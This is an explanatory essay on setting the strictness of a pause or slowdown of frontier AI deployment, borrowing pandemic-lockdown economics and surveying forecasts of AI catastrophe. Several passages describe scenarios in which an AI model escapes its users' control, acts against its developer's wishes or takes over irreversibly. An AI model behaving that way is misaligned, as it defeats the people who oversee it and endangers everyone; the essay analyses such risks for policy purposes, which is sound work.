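# How strict should a pause or staged slowdown of frontier AI deployment be?

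## What a pause or slowdown restricts, and what it means to set its strictness

A pause or staged slowdown of frontier AI deployment restricts the use of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its aim is to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as a vast cyberattack, an engineered pandemic or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The restriction also means that the benefits of these models, such as finding drugs, writing software and teaching, come later, reach fewer people or never come. These losses are the forgone benefits.

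Suppose testers find that a developer's new model can break into well-defended computer networks, and they cannot tell how often it would do so unasked. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it only to selected users such as hospitals and security firms, hold it for some months while testing continues, or shelve it for years. Several AI companies faced a version of this choice in 2026, and a government could face it for a whole industry. Choosing well requires estimates of the danger and the benefits, and a way to weigh them against each other.

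### Five settings

Strictness is how much a restriction holds back. It has five settings, which a decision-maker can adjust separately: the activity it restricts, the developers and users it covers, the share of use it holds back, its duration, and the exit condition, meaning what someone must show before the restriction ends. The table compares two hypothetical pauses, each of which a newspaper would call a six-month pause.

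| Setting | Pause A | Pause B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Sales to new customers | All use, including use inside the company |
| Coverage | One developer | Every frontier developer |
| Share of use held back | 20 percent | 100 percent |
| Duration | Six months | At least six months |
| Exit condition | The date arrives | Outside assessors accept a safety test |

Each developer covered by Pause A loses the equivalent of 1.2 months of full service (20 percent of six months), while each one under Pause B loses at least six months. If the assessors test the model once a month from the seventh month on, and it has a one-in-four chance of passing each time, Pause B lasts ten months on average. That makes it about eight times as strict as Pause A for each developer, without counting that Pause B covers all developers. The comparison is crude because the 20 percent of use that Pause A stops could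 include the most dangerous users or the most valuable ones.

Real proposals differ along the same lines. One rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another option caps risk directly, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) focuses more on which developers pause and when they can resume. When one developer's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, the other developers are told and also pause related work, and they all resume only once certain safety thresholds are met.

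A restriction can also be looser in practice than its wording suggests. The AI Futures Project considers a rule that all computing power must go to outside customers, and points out that companies could stockpile training data beforehand and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Enforcement therefore matters, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe under six rules. To enforce a ban on research, the regulator must check that no computing power is used to train or improve models. To enforce a cap on risk, it must rely on outside assessors to judge the risk, because no instrument measures it.

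### Deployment pauses and development pauses

In a deployment pause, the developer does not release a finished model, or withdraws it from use. In a development pause, the developer stops training stronger models. People use "pause" for both, though the two can restrict opposite things. The AI Futures Project's first option is a pure development pause, in which no company may improve its frontier models but customers keep full use of existing ones. The "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is also a pure development pause. It would block dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. A deployment pause does not stop the developer from training a successor, or from using the unreleased model internally to do so, unless the restriction also covers those activities.

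Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses separate variables for the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term he leaves loosely defined) is ready to deploy and for any deliberate wait between then and its release at scale. He expects safety work to go fastest early in that wait, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones. In many of the cases he models, the best course for people now alive is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, an option that a policy treating the two periods as one would miss.

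Much of the economic literature is about developing AI rather than deploying it. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and his limit on delay applies to the dates at which capabilities arrive. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth and might end humanity, but he does not separate training that AI from releasing it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) comes closest to a model of deployment, because it covers how quickly the sectors of an economy should adopt a technology that already exists.

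Results from a model of AI development may not carry over to a deployment pause. A development pause delays better services but leaves customers with today's, whereas a deployment pause withholds a service that is ready to sell. The risks also differ, in a way that depends on the distinction between state risk and step risk below.

The kind of harm should also decide which activity to restrict. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends capping the computing power that companies use for research if the worry is a sudden catastrophe from misaligned or misused AI, and taxing deployment if the worry is mass unemployment. It argues that how quickly workers lose their jobs depends on how intensively firms use the models. A cyber-capable model does not fit neatly into either case. Outsiders can misuse it only once they have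 access to it, so holding back its release directly addresses that danger.

### The marginal condition

How far should the developer turn each setting? The economist's answer is to tighten a restriction until the next step costs as much as the harm it avoids. Economists used the same rule to set the strictness of pandemic lockdowns. Let s be the strictness of one setting, p(s) the probability of catastrophe at that strictness, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B(s) the forgone benefits. The restriction's total expected cost is p(s) × L + B(s), and at its lowest point

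−p′(s) × L = B′(s).

The left side is how much a little more strictness lowers the probability of the loss, multiplied by the size of the loss. The right side is the extra benefit people forgo. If the left side is smaller from the first step, it is best to have no restriction. If the left side is still larger at the strictest setting, that setting is best.

An invented example shows why the net benefit of each additional month of a hold matters more than the total. A hold costs $4 billion in forgone benefits each month, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The first month of testing lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion. The second lowers it by 0.06 points ($6 billion) and the third by 0.03 points ($3 billion). The third month therefore loses $1 billion, and the developer should have released after two, even though the three-month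 hold as a whole avoids $19 billion of harm for $12 billion.

The rule can mislead when progress comes in steps rather than steadily. If a decisive test takes three months to run, the first two months avoid no harm by themselves, and anyone who judged the hold month by month would end it before the result came in. The right comparison is then between whole options, such as a three-month hold and no hold.

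The equation also needs to count everyone's harms and benefits, because a company's accounts include only part of each. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they can adopt the technology faster than is good for society. A developer's revenue leaves out what a service is worth to its users beyond the price they pay.

Acemoglu and Lensman derive their own version of the condition for each sector. A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the current chance of a disaster arriving, times the chance that the sector could not switch back, times the discounted loss from being stuck with the technology. They give language models in secondary schools as an example of a use that may be hard to reverse, since teachers might be unable to remove them even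 after finding that students learn less. For the developer with the finished model, this is an argument for starting with users whose access it can cut off quickly.

### Hazard, state risk and step risk

The probability in the marginal condition builds up over time. Economists track it with a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a total hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). This probability is lower than H because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

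The correction hardly matters unless the risk is high. For example, a 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. A policy that halved this hazard would reduce the probability to 50 percent, whereas halving the probability itself would give 37.5 percent.

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having a certain model in use. For example, it grows with each month that criminals can access a cyber-capable model. Step risk comes from moving to a more capable model, regardless of speed. For example, a first training run at a new level of capability has properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares state risk to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step risk to the danger of each stretch climbed.

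Slowing down can therefore add risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that when danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and cannot raise the total risk. This holds for a balanced speed-up of all technologies, including protective ones; speeding up only the dangerous ones can have the opposite effect. As an invented example, suppose that state risk is 0.002 a month and that the move to the next model carries a step risk of 0.05. Stretching the move from 12 months to 24 raises the total hazard from 0.074 to 0.098. The extra year improves safety only if researchers use it to cut the step risk by about half, or to lower the state risk.

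A development pause stops step risk while it lasts, but the state risk of existing models continues, as Gan notes. A deployment pause limits the new model's state risk because fewer people use it, and for less time. It comes too late to prevent any step risk from the training run. It can still postpone the step risk of a first release to millions of users, but it reduces that risk only if testers use the extra time.

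### Discounting, the value of a statistical life and utility curvature

Putting lives, money and time on one scale takes three more ideas.

Discounting gives less weight to what happens later. At 3 percent a year, $100 of benefit a year from now counts as about $97 today. Discounting lives over long periods gives results that few people accept. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh pointed out in a 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, that at 5 percent, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. In Bostrom's models, a higher discount rate favours a later launch when AGI would only make life longer, and an earlier one when it would also make life much better.

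The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people pay $10,000 each to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, the VSL is $10 million. Jones spreads that figure over 40 remaining years and gets $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Under his marginal condition, society should keep running the AI as long as the yearly chance of extinction, times six, is below the extra growth in consumption. With growth of 10 percent a year, an extinction risk of 1 percent a year passes (6 is less than 10) and a risk of 2 percent fails (12 is more than 10). Jones says he made up the two risk figures. The sixfold value of life has much firmer support, though it comes from how people treat small risks to themselves, which are different from the risk of extinction.

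Utility curvature describes how quickly extra income or extra years of life lose value to someone who already has much. An extra $10,000 matters far more to a person who earns $10,000 a year than to a millionaire. Curvature has a large effect on AI policy. At an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, Jones finds that a society with mild curvature (a coefficient of 1) should accept a total risk of about one in three in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop at a total risk of 4 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also reports that above a coefficient of 1, tolerance for extinction risk is very low however fast the economy would grow. Bostrom applies curvature to years of life, using a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics, and this somewhat lengthens his best waiting times. His coefficient and Jones's measure different things, so the smaller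 one doesn't imply a greater willingness to take the same risk.

### The order of the decision

The developer with the finished model can make the decision in steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. It first estimates how much risk each option would avoid and, separately, what benefits people would lose, then puts both in a common unit, usually money or years of life. Next it chooses how long to hold the model and whether to open access all at once or in stages. It then chooses the kind of limit, which might cap risk, cap delay or fix how computing power is allocated. After that, it considers rivals and may have to redo its first estimates, because a hold avoids less risk if a competitor releases a similar model a month later.

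The last step is to decide who may review the limit and tighten or loosen it, how often, and on what evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan changes from a launch date to a rule for releasing early after repeated passes and waiting after failures. The rule's value depends on whether the people in charge will act on a failed test.

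## How economists set the strictness of pandemic lockdowns

In 2020 governments had to decide how much of ordinary life to stop, for whom and for how long. Restrictions were meant to slow a deadly disease, but they also cost people income. Within weeks, economists applied the marginal condition to this decision. Their models put a number on every term of the condition, so readers can see which assumptions determine the answer.

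### A disease model with a planner

The starting point is the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population into susceptible people, who can still catch the disease, infected people, and recovered people, who are immune. If S, I and R are their shares of the population, then each day

change in S = −βSI

change in I = βSI − γI

change in R = γI.

The rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. New infections depend on S times I because each one requires contact between a susceptible person and an infected one.

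Infections grow as long as βS is larger than γ. Suppose β is 0.20 and the illness lasts 18 days, so that γ is 1/18. An infected person then infects 3.6 others at the start, and infections fall only once less than 28 percent of the population is still susceptible, which is the threshold for herd immunity. An unchecked epidemic overshoots this threshold because many people are still infected at that point, and with these values it eventually infects about 97 percent of the population.

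Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, used these values and added a planner, an imagined government that chooses the share q of susceptible and infected people to keep at home each day. Some contacts continue in a lockdown, so each person kept home drops out of only a fraction θ of infectious meetings. New infections become

βSI(1 − θq)².

The square appears because the lockdown keeps both infected and susceptible people from meeting others. If θ is 0.5 and the planner keeps 60 percent of people at home, new infections fall by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

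People at home produce nothing in this model. With w for a person's daily output, v for the value of a life and d(I) for the share of infected people who die each day, the cost of a day is

wq(S + I) + v × d(I) × I.

The planner minimises the discounted sum of these daily costs until a vaccine and a cure arrive, which takes a year and a half on average. Keeping one more person home for a day costs w. It also prevents some infections, and calculus gives the number: 2θβ(1 − θq) × SI/(S + I). Each prevented infection is worth an amount λ, made up of the death it might cause and the further infections it would lead to, minus the immunity the person would have gained. The planner tightens the lockdown until the two sides balance:

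w = λ × 2θβ(1 − θq) × SI/(S + I).

Alvarez and colleagues take output per person as $65,000 a year, or $178 a day. This example assumes that preventing an infection is worth $30,000, an invented figure. When 1 percent of people are infected and everyone else is susceptible, keeping the first person home for a day prevents $59 of harm. That is less than the $178 of output lost, so the planner should not start a lockdown. The harm prevented is $175 when 3 percent are infected, which is almost enough, and $230 when 4 percent are infected, which justifies starting. Each further person kept home prevents a little less harm, because fewer contacts remain to remove. If 4 percent are infected, the benefit falls to $178 once about 45 percent of people are at home.

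The best lockdown therefore changes as the epidemic does. It tightens when infections rise, because keeping each person home then prevents more infections. Preventing an infection is also worth more when crowded hospitals make each case deadlier, or when a vaccine may come soon and a postponed infection may never happen, but worth less as the population nears herd immunity and each infected person passes the disease to fewer others.

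More than one plan can satisfy the equation. A planner can hold infections down until a vaccine arrives, or let the disease spread at a controlled pace until the population reaches herd immunity. A planner who only makes small adjustments to one of these plans will not discover that the other is better, so Alvarez and colleagues had to search the whole range of plans by computer.

### How the assumptions decide the answer

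In Alvarez, Argente and Lippi's baseline case, with 1 percent of people infected at the outset, the best lockdown starts after two weeks, covers 60 percent of the population after a month and 20 percent after three months, and ends after about four months. The lost output equals 8 percent of a year's GDP. The version published a year later, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (2021), puts the share at almost 50 percent after a month and the duration at slightly under four months.

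The value of a life does much of the work:

| Value of a life, in multiples of yearly GDP per person | Best lockdown |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 50 days, with a lower peak |
| 20 (baseline, about $1.3 million) | About four months |
| 30 | Slightly over six months |
| 80 | At the highest feasible rate for about eight months |
| 140 | At the highest feasible rate for about ten months |

The baseline of 20 comes from counting years of life. Covid's victims were mostly old, so the economists assumed that each lost about ten years. They valued a year at three times annual consumption and took consumption as two thirds of GDP (10 × 3 × 2/3 = 20). Economists more often value a statistical life at about $10 million, which is close to 150 times GDP per person and beyond the table's bottom row. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) uses this model to illustrate how policy models contain ethical assumptions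 that readers may not notice. In this model, a death counts for less when the person had fewer years left, and that assumption shortens the lockdown from most of a year to four months.

Two factual assumptions matter about as much. The baseline assumes that the death rate rises from 1 percent of infected people to 3 percent as hospitals fill. If it stays at 1 percent, the best policy is essentially no lockdown. The baseline also sets the lockdown's effectiveness, θ, at 0.5, which is a guess; the economists say they have no hard evidence for it. At 0.3, the lockdown should end after two months, because a less effective lockdown loses the same output but prevents fewer infections.

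*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) presents a model in which people catch the disease partly by shopping and working, so they cut back on both on their own. The government restricts them further with a policy that works like a tax on consumption. If no vaccine is possible, the best policy in the model is to tighten restrictions gradually as infections rise and loosen them as infections fall, but severe restrictions should start at once if a vaccine may come.

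The fullest version of the model includes overstretched hospitals and the chance of a vaccine or treatment. The best policy in that version deepens the first-year fall in consumption from 7 percent to 22 percent and lowers deaths from 0.40 to 0.26 percent of the population, saving about half a million American lives. Those figures are for the case in which no vaccine or treatment ever arrives. A government that abandons the policy early gets a short recovery, followed by a surge of infections, a second recession and more deaths in total.

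The same economists also calculated what would happen if the government knew who was infected and isolated only them. The recession would almost disappear and very few people would die. No government had tests good enough for this in early 2020, but the result shows that much of the cost of a lockdown comes from not knowing whom to restrict. Alvarez and colleagues found a smaller gain, worth about 2 percent of a year's GDP, from a test that only identifies people who have recovered so that they can go back to work.

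### Restricting some people more than others

Governments could easily use age as a substitute for knowing who was likely to spread Covid or be harmed by it. Infected people over 65 died at about 60 times the rate of those aged 20 to 49. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021) split the population into three age groups with death rates of 0.1, 1 and 6 percent, and assumed that a vaccine would arrive after a year and a half. They calculated the lowest economic loss for each level of deaths so that they didn't have to pick one value of a life.

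| Policy | Economic loss if deaths stay at 0.1 percent of adults | Deaths if the loss stays at 10 percent of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Same lockdown for everyone | 25.9 percent of a year's GDP | 0.72 percent of adults |
| Stricter lockdown for over-65s | 17.6 percent of a year's GDP | 0.27 percent of adults |

Also treating the young and the middle-aged differently from each other brought almost no further benefit. These plans restrict younger people mainly to keep them from infecting the old, and a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old differ little in that risk. Adding more testing and reducing contact between age groups cut the loss to 4.8 percent of GDP, with deaths still at 0.1 percent.

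The calculation also shows that the best policy can depend heavily on a single number, the value assigned to an average young person's life. Raising that value from $2.8 million to $3.8 million changes the best uniform policy from aiming for herd immunity, with 0.72 percent deaths, to waiting for the vaccine, with 0.1 percent deaths.

One could object that the plan with the fewest deaths is unfair, because it confines people over 65 until the vaccine arrives. In the model, confining them also has little economic cost, because few of them work. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a personal cost of confinement for every age group, equal to 30 percent of a younger worker's wage, the gains from targeting remained similar. They did not study whether people would comply or how people would change their behaviour in response.

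### How much was caution and how much was orders

Much of the change in people's behaviour came before any order. Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, used mobile phone location data to track activity in the United States. In the week after the declaration of a national emergency on March 13, when stay-at-home orders covered hardly anyone, visits to shops and leisure venues fell by 34 percentage points and activity at workplaces fell by 29. Over the next week, as orders spread to half the country, each fell by another 10 points. Activity also fell in Stockholm, where the government imposed few restrictions, but by less than in Oslo and Copenhagen.

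Farboodi and colleagues also cite the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, who used phone location data from the company SafeGraph. They found that activity fell by 60 percentage points and that stay-at-home orders explained only 7 of those points.

Voluntary caution still falls short of what a social planner would choose. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people do not know whether they are infected. Someone deciding whether to go to a restaurant considers the risk of catching the disease there but ignores the risk of passing it on, while the planner considers both. Because infections depend on the activity of both people who meet, the cost of infection is multiplied by 2 in the planner's marginal condition and by 1 in the individual's. The planner and the individual also put different values on avoiding an infection, so the optimal level of activity is not simply half of what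 individuals would choose.

Because of this difference, people left to themselves wait until the risk is noticeable and then cut back sharply. The planner cuts activity by about 40 percent on the first day and keeps restrictions in place, easing them slowly, for years or until there is a cure. The planner's policy lowers the expected cost of the epidemic, counting both deaths and lost activity in money, from $12,700 to $8,100 per person.

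That plan is far longer than the four months in Alvarez and colleagues' baseline. Both groups apply the same condition, so the difference comes from their inputs. Farboodi and colleagues reach the longer plan even though they hold the death rate constant, an assumption under which Alvarez and colleagues recommend essentially no lockdown. Raising the value of a life in Alvarez and colleagues' model moves its answer toward that of Farboodi and colleagues, which suggests that the economics of lockdowns supports no particular strictness until someone has settled the inputs.

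By July 1, 2020, Covid had killed 129,000 Americans. Farboodi and colleagues estimate that it would have killed 1,925,000 if nobody had changed their behaviour and 564,000 if people had only protected themselves. They attribute the 435,000 lives between that second figure and the actual toll to both compulsory distancing and concern for others, so 435,000 is at best an upper limit on the number of lives the lockdown orders saved. They calculate that there would have been 5,500 deaths under the best policy from March 13 on.

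Private caution falls short in later models, though by different amounts. Jones, Philippon and Venkateswaran (2021), in *Optimal Mitigation Policies in a Pandemic*, calculate that private caution lowers total deaths by 24 percent and the best policy by 48 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that their best uniform policy for limiting deaths would have led to about 175,500 American deaths after nine months, compared with an actual total of about 320,000 by the end of 2020. These models have known weaknesses, and their results are better evidence of what a well-designed policy could have added than of what the actual orders did.

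Goolsbee and Syverson's result is the most direct evidence on the effect of the orders, but it is easy to overinterpret. If activity was at 40 percent of normal with orders and would have been at 47 percent without them, and new infections are proportional to the square of activity, then the orders cut the rate of new infections by about 28 percent. If people would have stayed home anyway, the orders also caused only a small part of the lost output. Some of the caution that counts as voluntary may also have come from government, since people take an emergency declaration as a sign that the danger is serious. Orders most likely had a real but secondary effect on a public that was already protecting itself.

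### What carries over to AI

Return to the developer with a finished model that can break into well-defended networks. A good deal of the lockdown reasoning applies to it.

*Harm to others.* A developer bears only part of the damage if criminals use its model, much as an infected person bears none of the harm from passing on a disease. The pandemic evidence also suggests that a rule should be compared with what people would do without it. If the developer would hold back its model for two months anyway to protect its reputation, a rule that requires three months avoids only one month's risk and forgoes only one month's benefits.

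However, private caution is likely to reduce AI risk less than it reduced Covid risk. A person who feared Covid could be safer by staying home, but a hospital that refuses to use the cyber-capable model is no safer from criminals who do use it. Potential victims can improve general defences, such as network security, but other useful caution has to come from the developer and its customers, who bear only part of the harm. The precise doubling in Farboodi and colleagues' model also doesn't apply to AI, because it comes from the way people meet.

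A developer could target its restrictions, giving access to hospitals and security firms but not to anonymous users. Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest that one well-chosen division can bring most of the gain from targeting, without a detailed ranking of every customer. But the division has to follow a large difference in risk that is easy to see. Their study divided people by age, which can be checked on an identity card, but a criminal who wants access to a model can pose as a security researcher or buy someone else's account. Targeting users also helps little if the danger comes from the model itself, since a model that escapes human control at one customer's site can endanger everyone.

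The planner's solution sets how strict the lockdown should be for each state of the epidemic, so strictness changes over time only as the epidemic does. A similar rule for an AI developer would tie access to test results and the state of defences. Gradual adoption can also be a source of learning, which the lockdown models leave out. Better information is valuable in both cases because it allows narrower restrictions. A test that shows which uses are dangerous could allow the rest to go ahead, as an infection test allows healthy people to work.

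Acemoglu and colleagues note that Covid testing can lead people to take fewer voluntary precautions, especially those at high risk. A developer's customers might likewise drop their own safeguards once a model has passed an official safety test, and the regulator would then have to count that loss against the value of the test.

### What does not carry over

The planner tightens or loosens the lockdown according to I, the share of people infected. This share was hard to measure even for Covid. In early 2020 some researchers thought there were at least ten times as many infections as had been recorded. But new case and death counts came in every day, so people soon noticed wrong estimates. There is no such count for catastrophic AI risk. A year would pass without a catastrophe 89 percent of the time if the risk were 1 percent a month, and 99 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent. A quiet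 year therefore hardly helps to tell a serious danger from one a tenth as large. Smaller incidents, such as attempted break-ins, provide some evidence, but someone has to judge how they relate to the larger danger.

Alvarez and colleagues took their baseline death rate of 1 percent partly from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship where doctors had tested passengers extensively. Halving that rate shortens the optimal lockdown in their model by about a month, so a moderate error would not have ruined the policy. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes, and estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

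If 100,000 people catch a disease that kills 1 percent of them, about 1,000 die, and chance changes that total by only a few dozen. A planner can therefore treat deaths as a steady cost, like lost output, and correct the policy after a bad month. If a catastrophe ends humanity, nobody can correct the policy afterwards. Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe that could do so by the loss still gives an expected cost, but actual losses won't average out to that figure over many months. Economists estimate the value of a life from small risks, so comparisons between spending on Covid and spending on AI risk, such as Charles Jones's, need care.

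*Easy reversal.* A government can reopen shops and close them again a few weeks later, though this can harm the economy, as in Eichenbaum and colleagues' second recession. A developer can cut off customers who reach its model through its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download, or undo break-ins that the model has already made possible. Holding a model back is easier to undo than releasing it, because the developer can still release it later. This favours starting strict, but only to the extent that the delay does little harm. Delay can also do irreversible harm if a patient dies waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

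Lockdown models also include a way out of lockdown, through herd immunity or a vaccine. For a cyber-capable AI model, the nearest equivalent of herd immunity would be defenders using it to find and repair weaknesses until attackers have few left to exploit. No similar process reduces the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. For that risk, the counterpart of a vaccine is safety research, and its progress depends on how people use the pause. In Eichenbaum and colleagues' version without a vaccine, a permanent lockdown can stop the disease from spreading, but infections return whenever the government lifts it. A deployment pause has the same defect if nobody improves the model's safety or the world's defences in the meantime, because the model is then as dangerous at release as it was when the pause began.

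## Estimating how much catastrophic risk a restriction avoids

The marginal condition depends on how much a restriction changes the probability of catastrophe. The overall danger of frontier AI matters because it limits how large that change can be. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends an international slowdown. One participant in an online discussion of it sees a 98 percent chance of extinction or lost human control if research continues much as it has, but thinks that regulating the research while letting it continue would hardly help. On those beliefs, a moderate restriction avoids almost no risk. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent and expects six months of testing to remove most of it has a much better reason to support a six-month hold.

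Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting danger is lower. These drops are 24 and 11 percentage points, but the rule removes about half of the total hazard in both cases. Estimating avoided risk therefore requires judging both how much hazard there would be without the restriction and what share of it the restriction removes.

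### The parts of the difference

Suppose the developer with the finished model that can break into well-defended networks is considering a three-month hold. The hazard it would avoid is

U + K + D − O.

U is the hazard from the model's use that the hold prevents, whether criminals misuse the model or it escapes its users' control. K is the later hazard that safety work during the hold removes, and D is the later hazard that defences built during the hold remove. O is the hazard the hold adds. In this invented example, the model creates a hazard of 0.002 a month until a safer successor replaces it 24 months from now.

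| Part | Assumption | Change in total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Use prevented (U) | Three months at 0.002 | −0.0060 |
| Safety work (K) | Cuts the hazard of the other 21 months by 10 percent | −0.0042 |
| Defences (D) | Cut what remains by 20 percent | −0.0076 |
| Offsets (O) | The hold adds some risk elsewhere | +0.0030 |
| Total | | −0.0148 |

Total hazard falls from 0.048 to about 0.033, and the probability of catastrophe from 4.7 to 3.3 percent.

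The first row is easy to overstate. If the successor also arrives three months late, people still use the dangerous model for 24 months, so the hold prevents no use and the total reduction shrinks to 0.0104. Delaying the start of exposure reduces the total only if something ends the exposure on a date that the hold does not change.

Safety work and defences count towards the risk a restriction avoids only if they would not have existed by the same date without it. The developer's researchers would keep working after a release, and a fix they found in the third month could be added to a model already in use. Waiting for that fix helps if the model could do irreversible harm in the months before it, or if delaying the release frees people and computing power to find it sooner. Waiting helps most with a model that anyone can download, because a later fix never reaches the copies people already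 have.

People leave out the offsets more often than any other part of the estimate. The AI Futures Project warns that chips not used for capability research would pile up under an international slowdown, and could drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A critic in the *AI 2040* discussion argues that limits on data centres leave researchers free to discover and publish a learning algorithm that needs far less computing power. A defender of the plan replied that it also includes significant efforts to slow such discoveries. A rival may also release a similar model during the hold.

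A legal hold avoids less risk if developers would hold back their most dangerous models anyway, just as pandemic restrictions avoided less risk if people would have been cautious without them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon impose restrictions. Others argued that such voluntary restraint replaces government action.

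### Where the probabilities come from

Every available estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgment. The AI Futures Project offers the most useful pair of estimates, one with a restriction and one without. In its example, outside assessors consider the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent. Capping the risk that companies may create reduces the chance of takeover to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

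The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also struggles to define a takeover. One could date it from the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only from the death of a billion people, by which time governments may have long since lost the power to intervene.

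Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if something like Plan A happens, as Rodriguez and Cox report in their notes to a podcast episode. This figure and the 75 percent cover different events and periods, so the 60-point difference between them does not measure how much risk the plan avoids.

Other forecasts are lower. According to Gan, Samotsvety Forecasting estimated in 2022 that there was a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is a hazard of about 0.0003 a month, roughly 1/250 of the monthly average in the AI Futures Project's full-speed case. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, and the developer cannot work out from the 25 percent how much of it falls in the next three months.

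Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked for the probability, with no end date, that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Gan puts the medians in surveys of AI researchers at 5 to 10 percent.

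Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a public event at Harvard University where the audience answered a slightly different version of the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend.

Individual estimates circulate widely in the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much milder than extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimates a 70 percent risk within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.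 This estimate is closer to what the developer needs, but it lacks a matching figure for a world with a slowdown.

In the AI Futures Project's example, lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent means removing 63 percent of the total hazard. The last column of the table shows how much risk a restriction would avoid at several of these starting points if it removed the same share of the hazard.

| Starting judgment | Event and period | Probability | Risk avoided |
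|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Takeover during an 18-month takeoff | 75 percent | 35 points |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by 2100 | 25 percent | 15 points |
| Researchers, higher median | Extinction or similar, wording varies | 10 percent | 6 points |
| Researchers, lower median | Extinction or similar, no end date | 5 percent | 3 points |

The avoided risk differs by a factor of eleven between the top and bottom rows, and the true disagreement may be wider because the share of risk that a restriction removes may also vary. One researcher might put the risk at 5 percent because making AI safe seems easy to them, in which case extra time for safety work would remove most of the danger. Another might choose the same figure because they think AI will never become powerful enough to take over, and would expect a pause to achieve little. The lower figures may also account for the chance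 that governments impose restrictions, in which case they understate the risk without restrictions.

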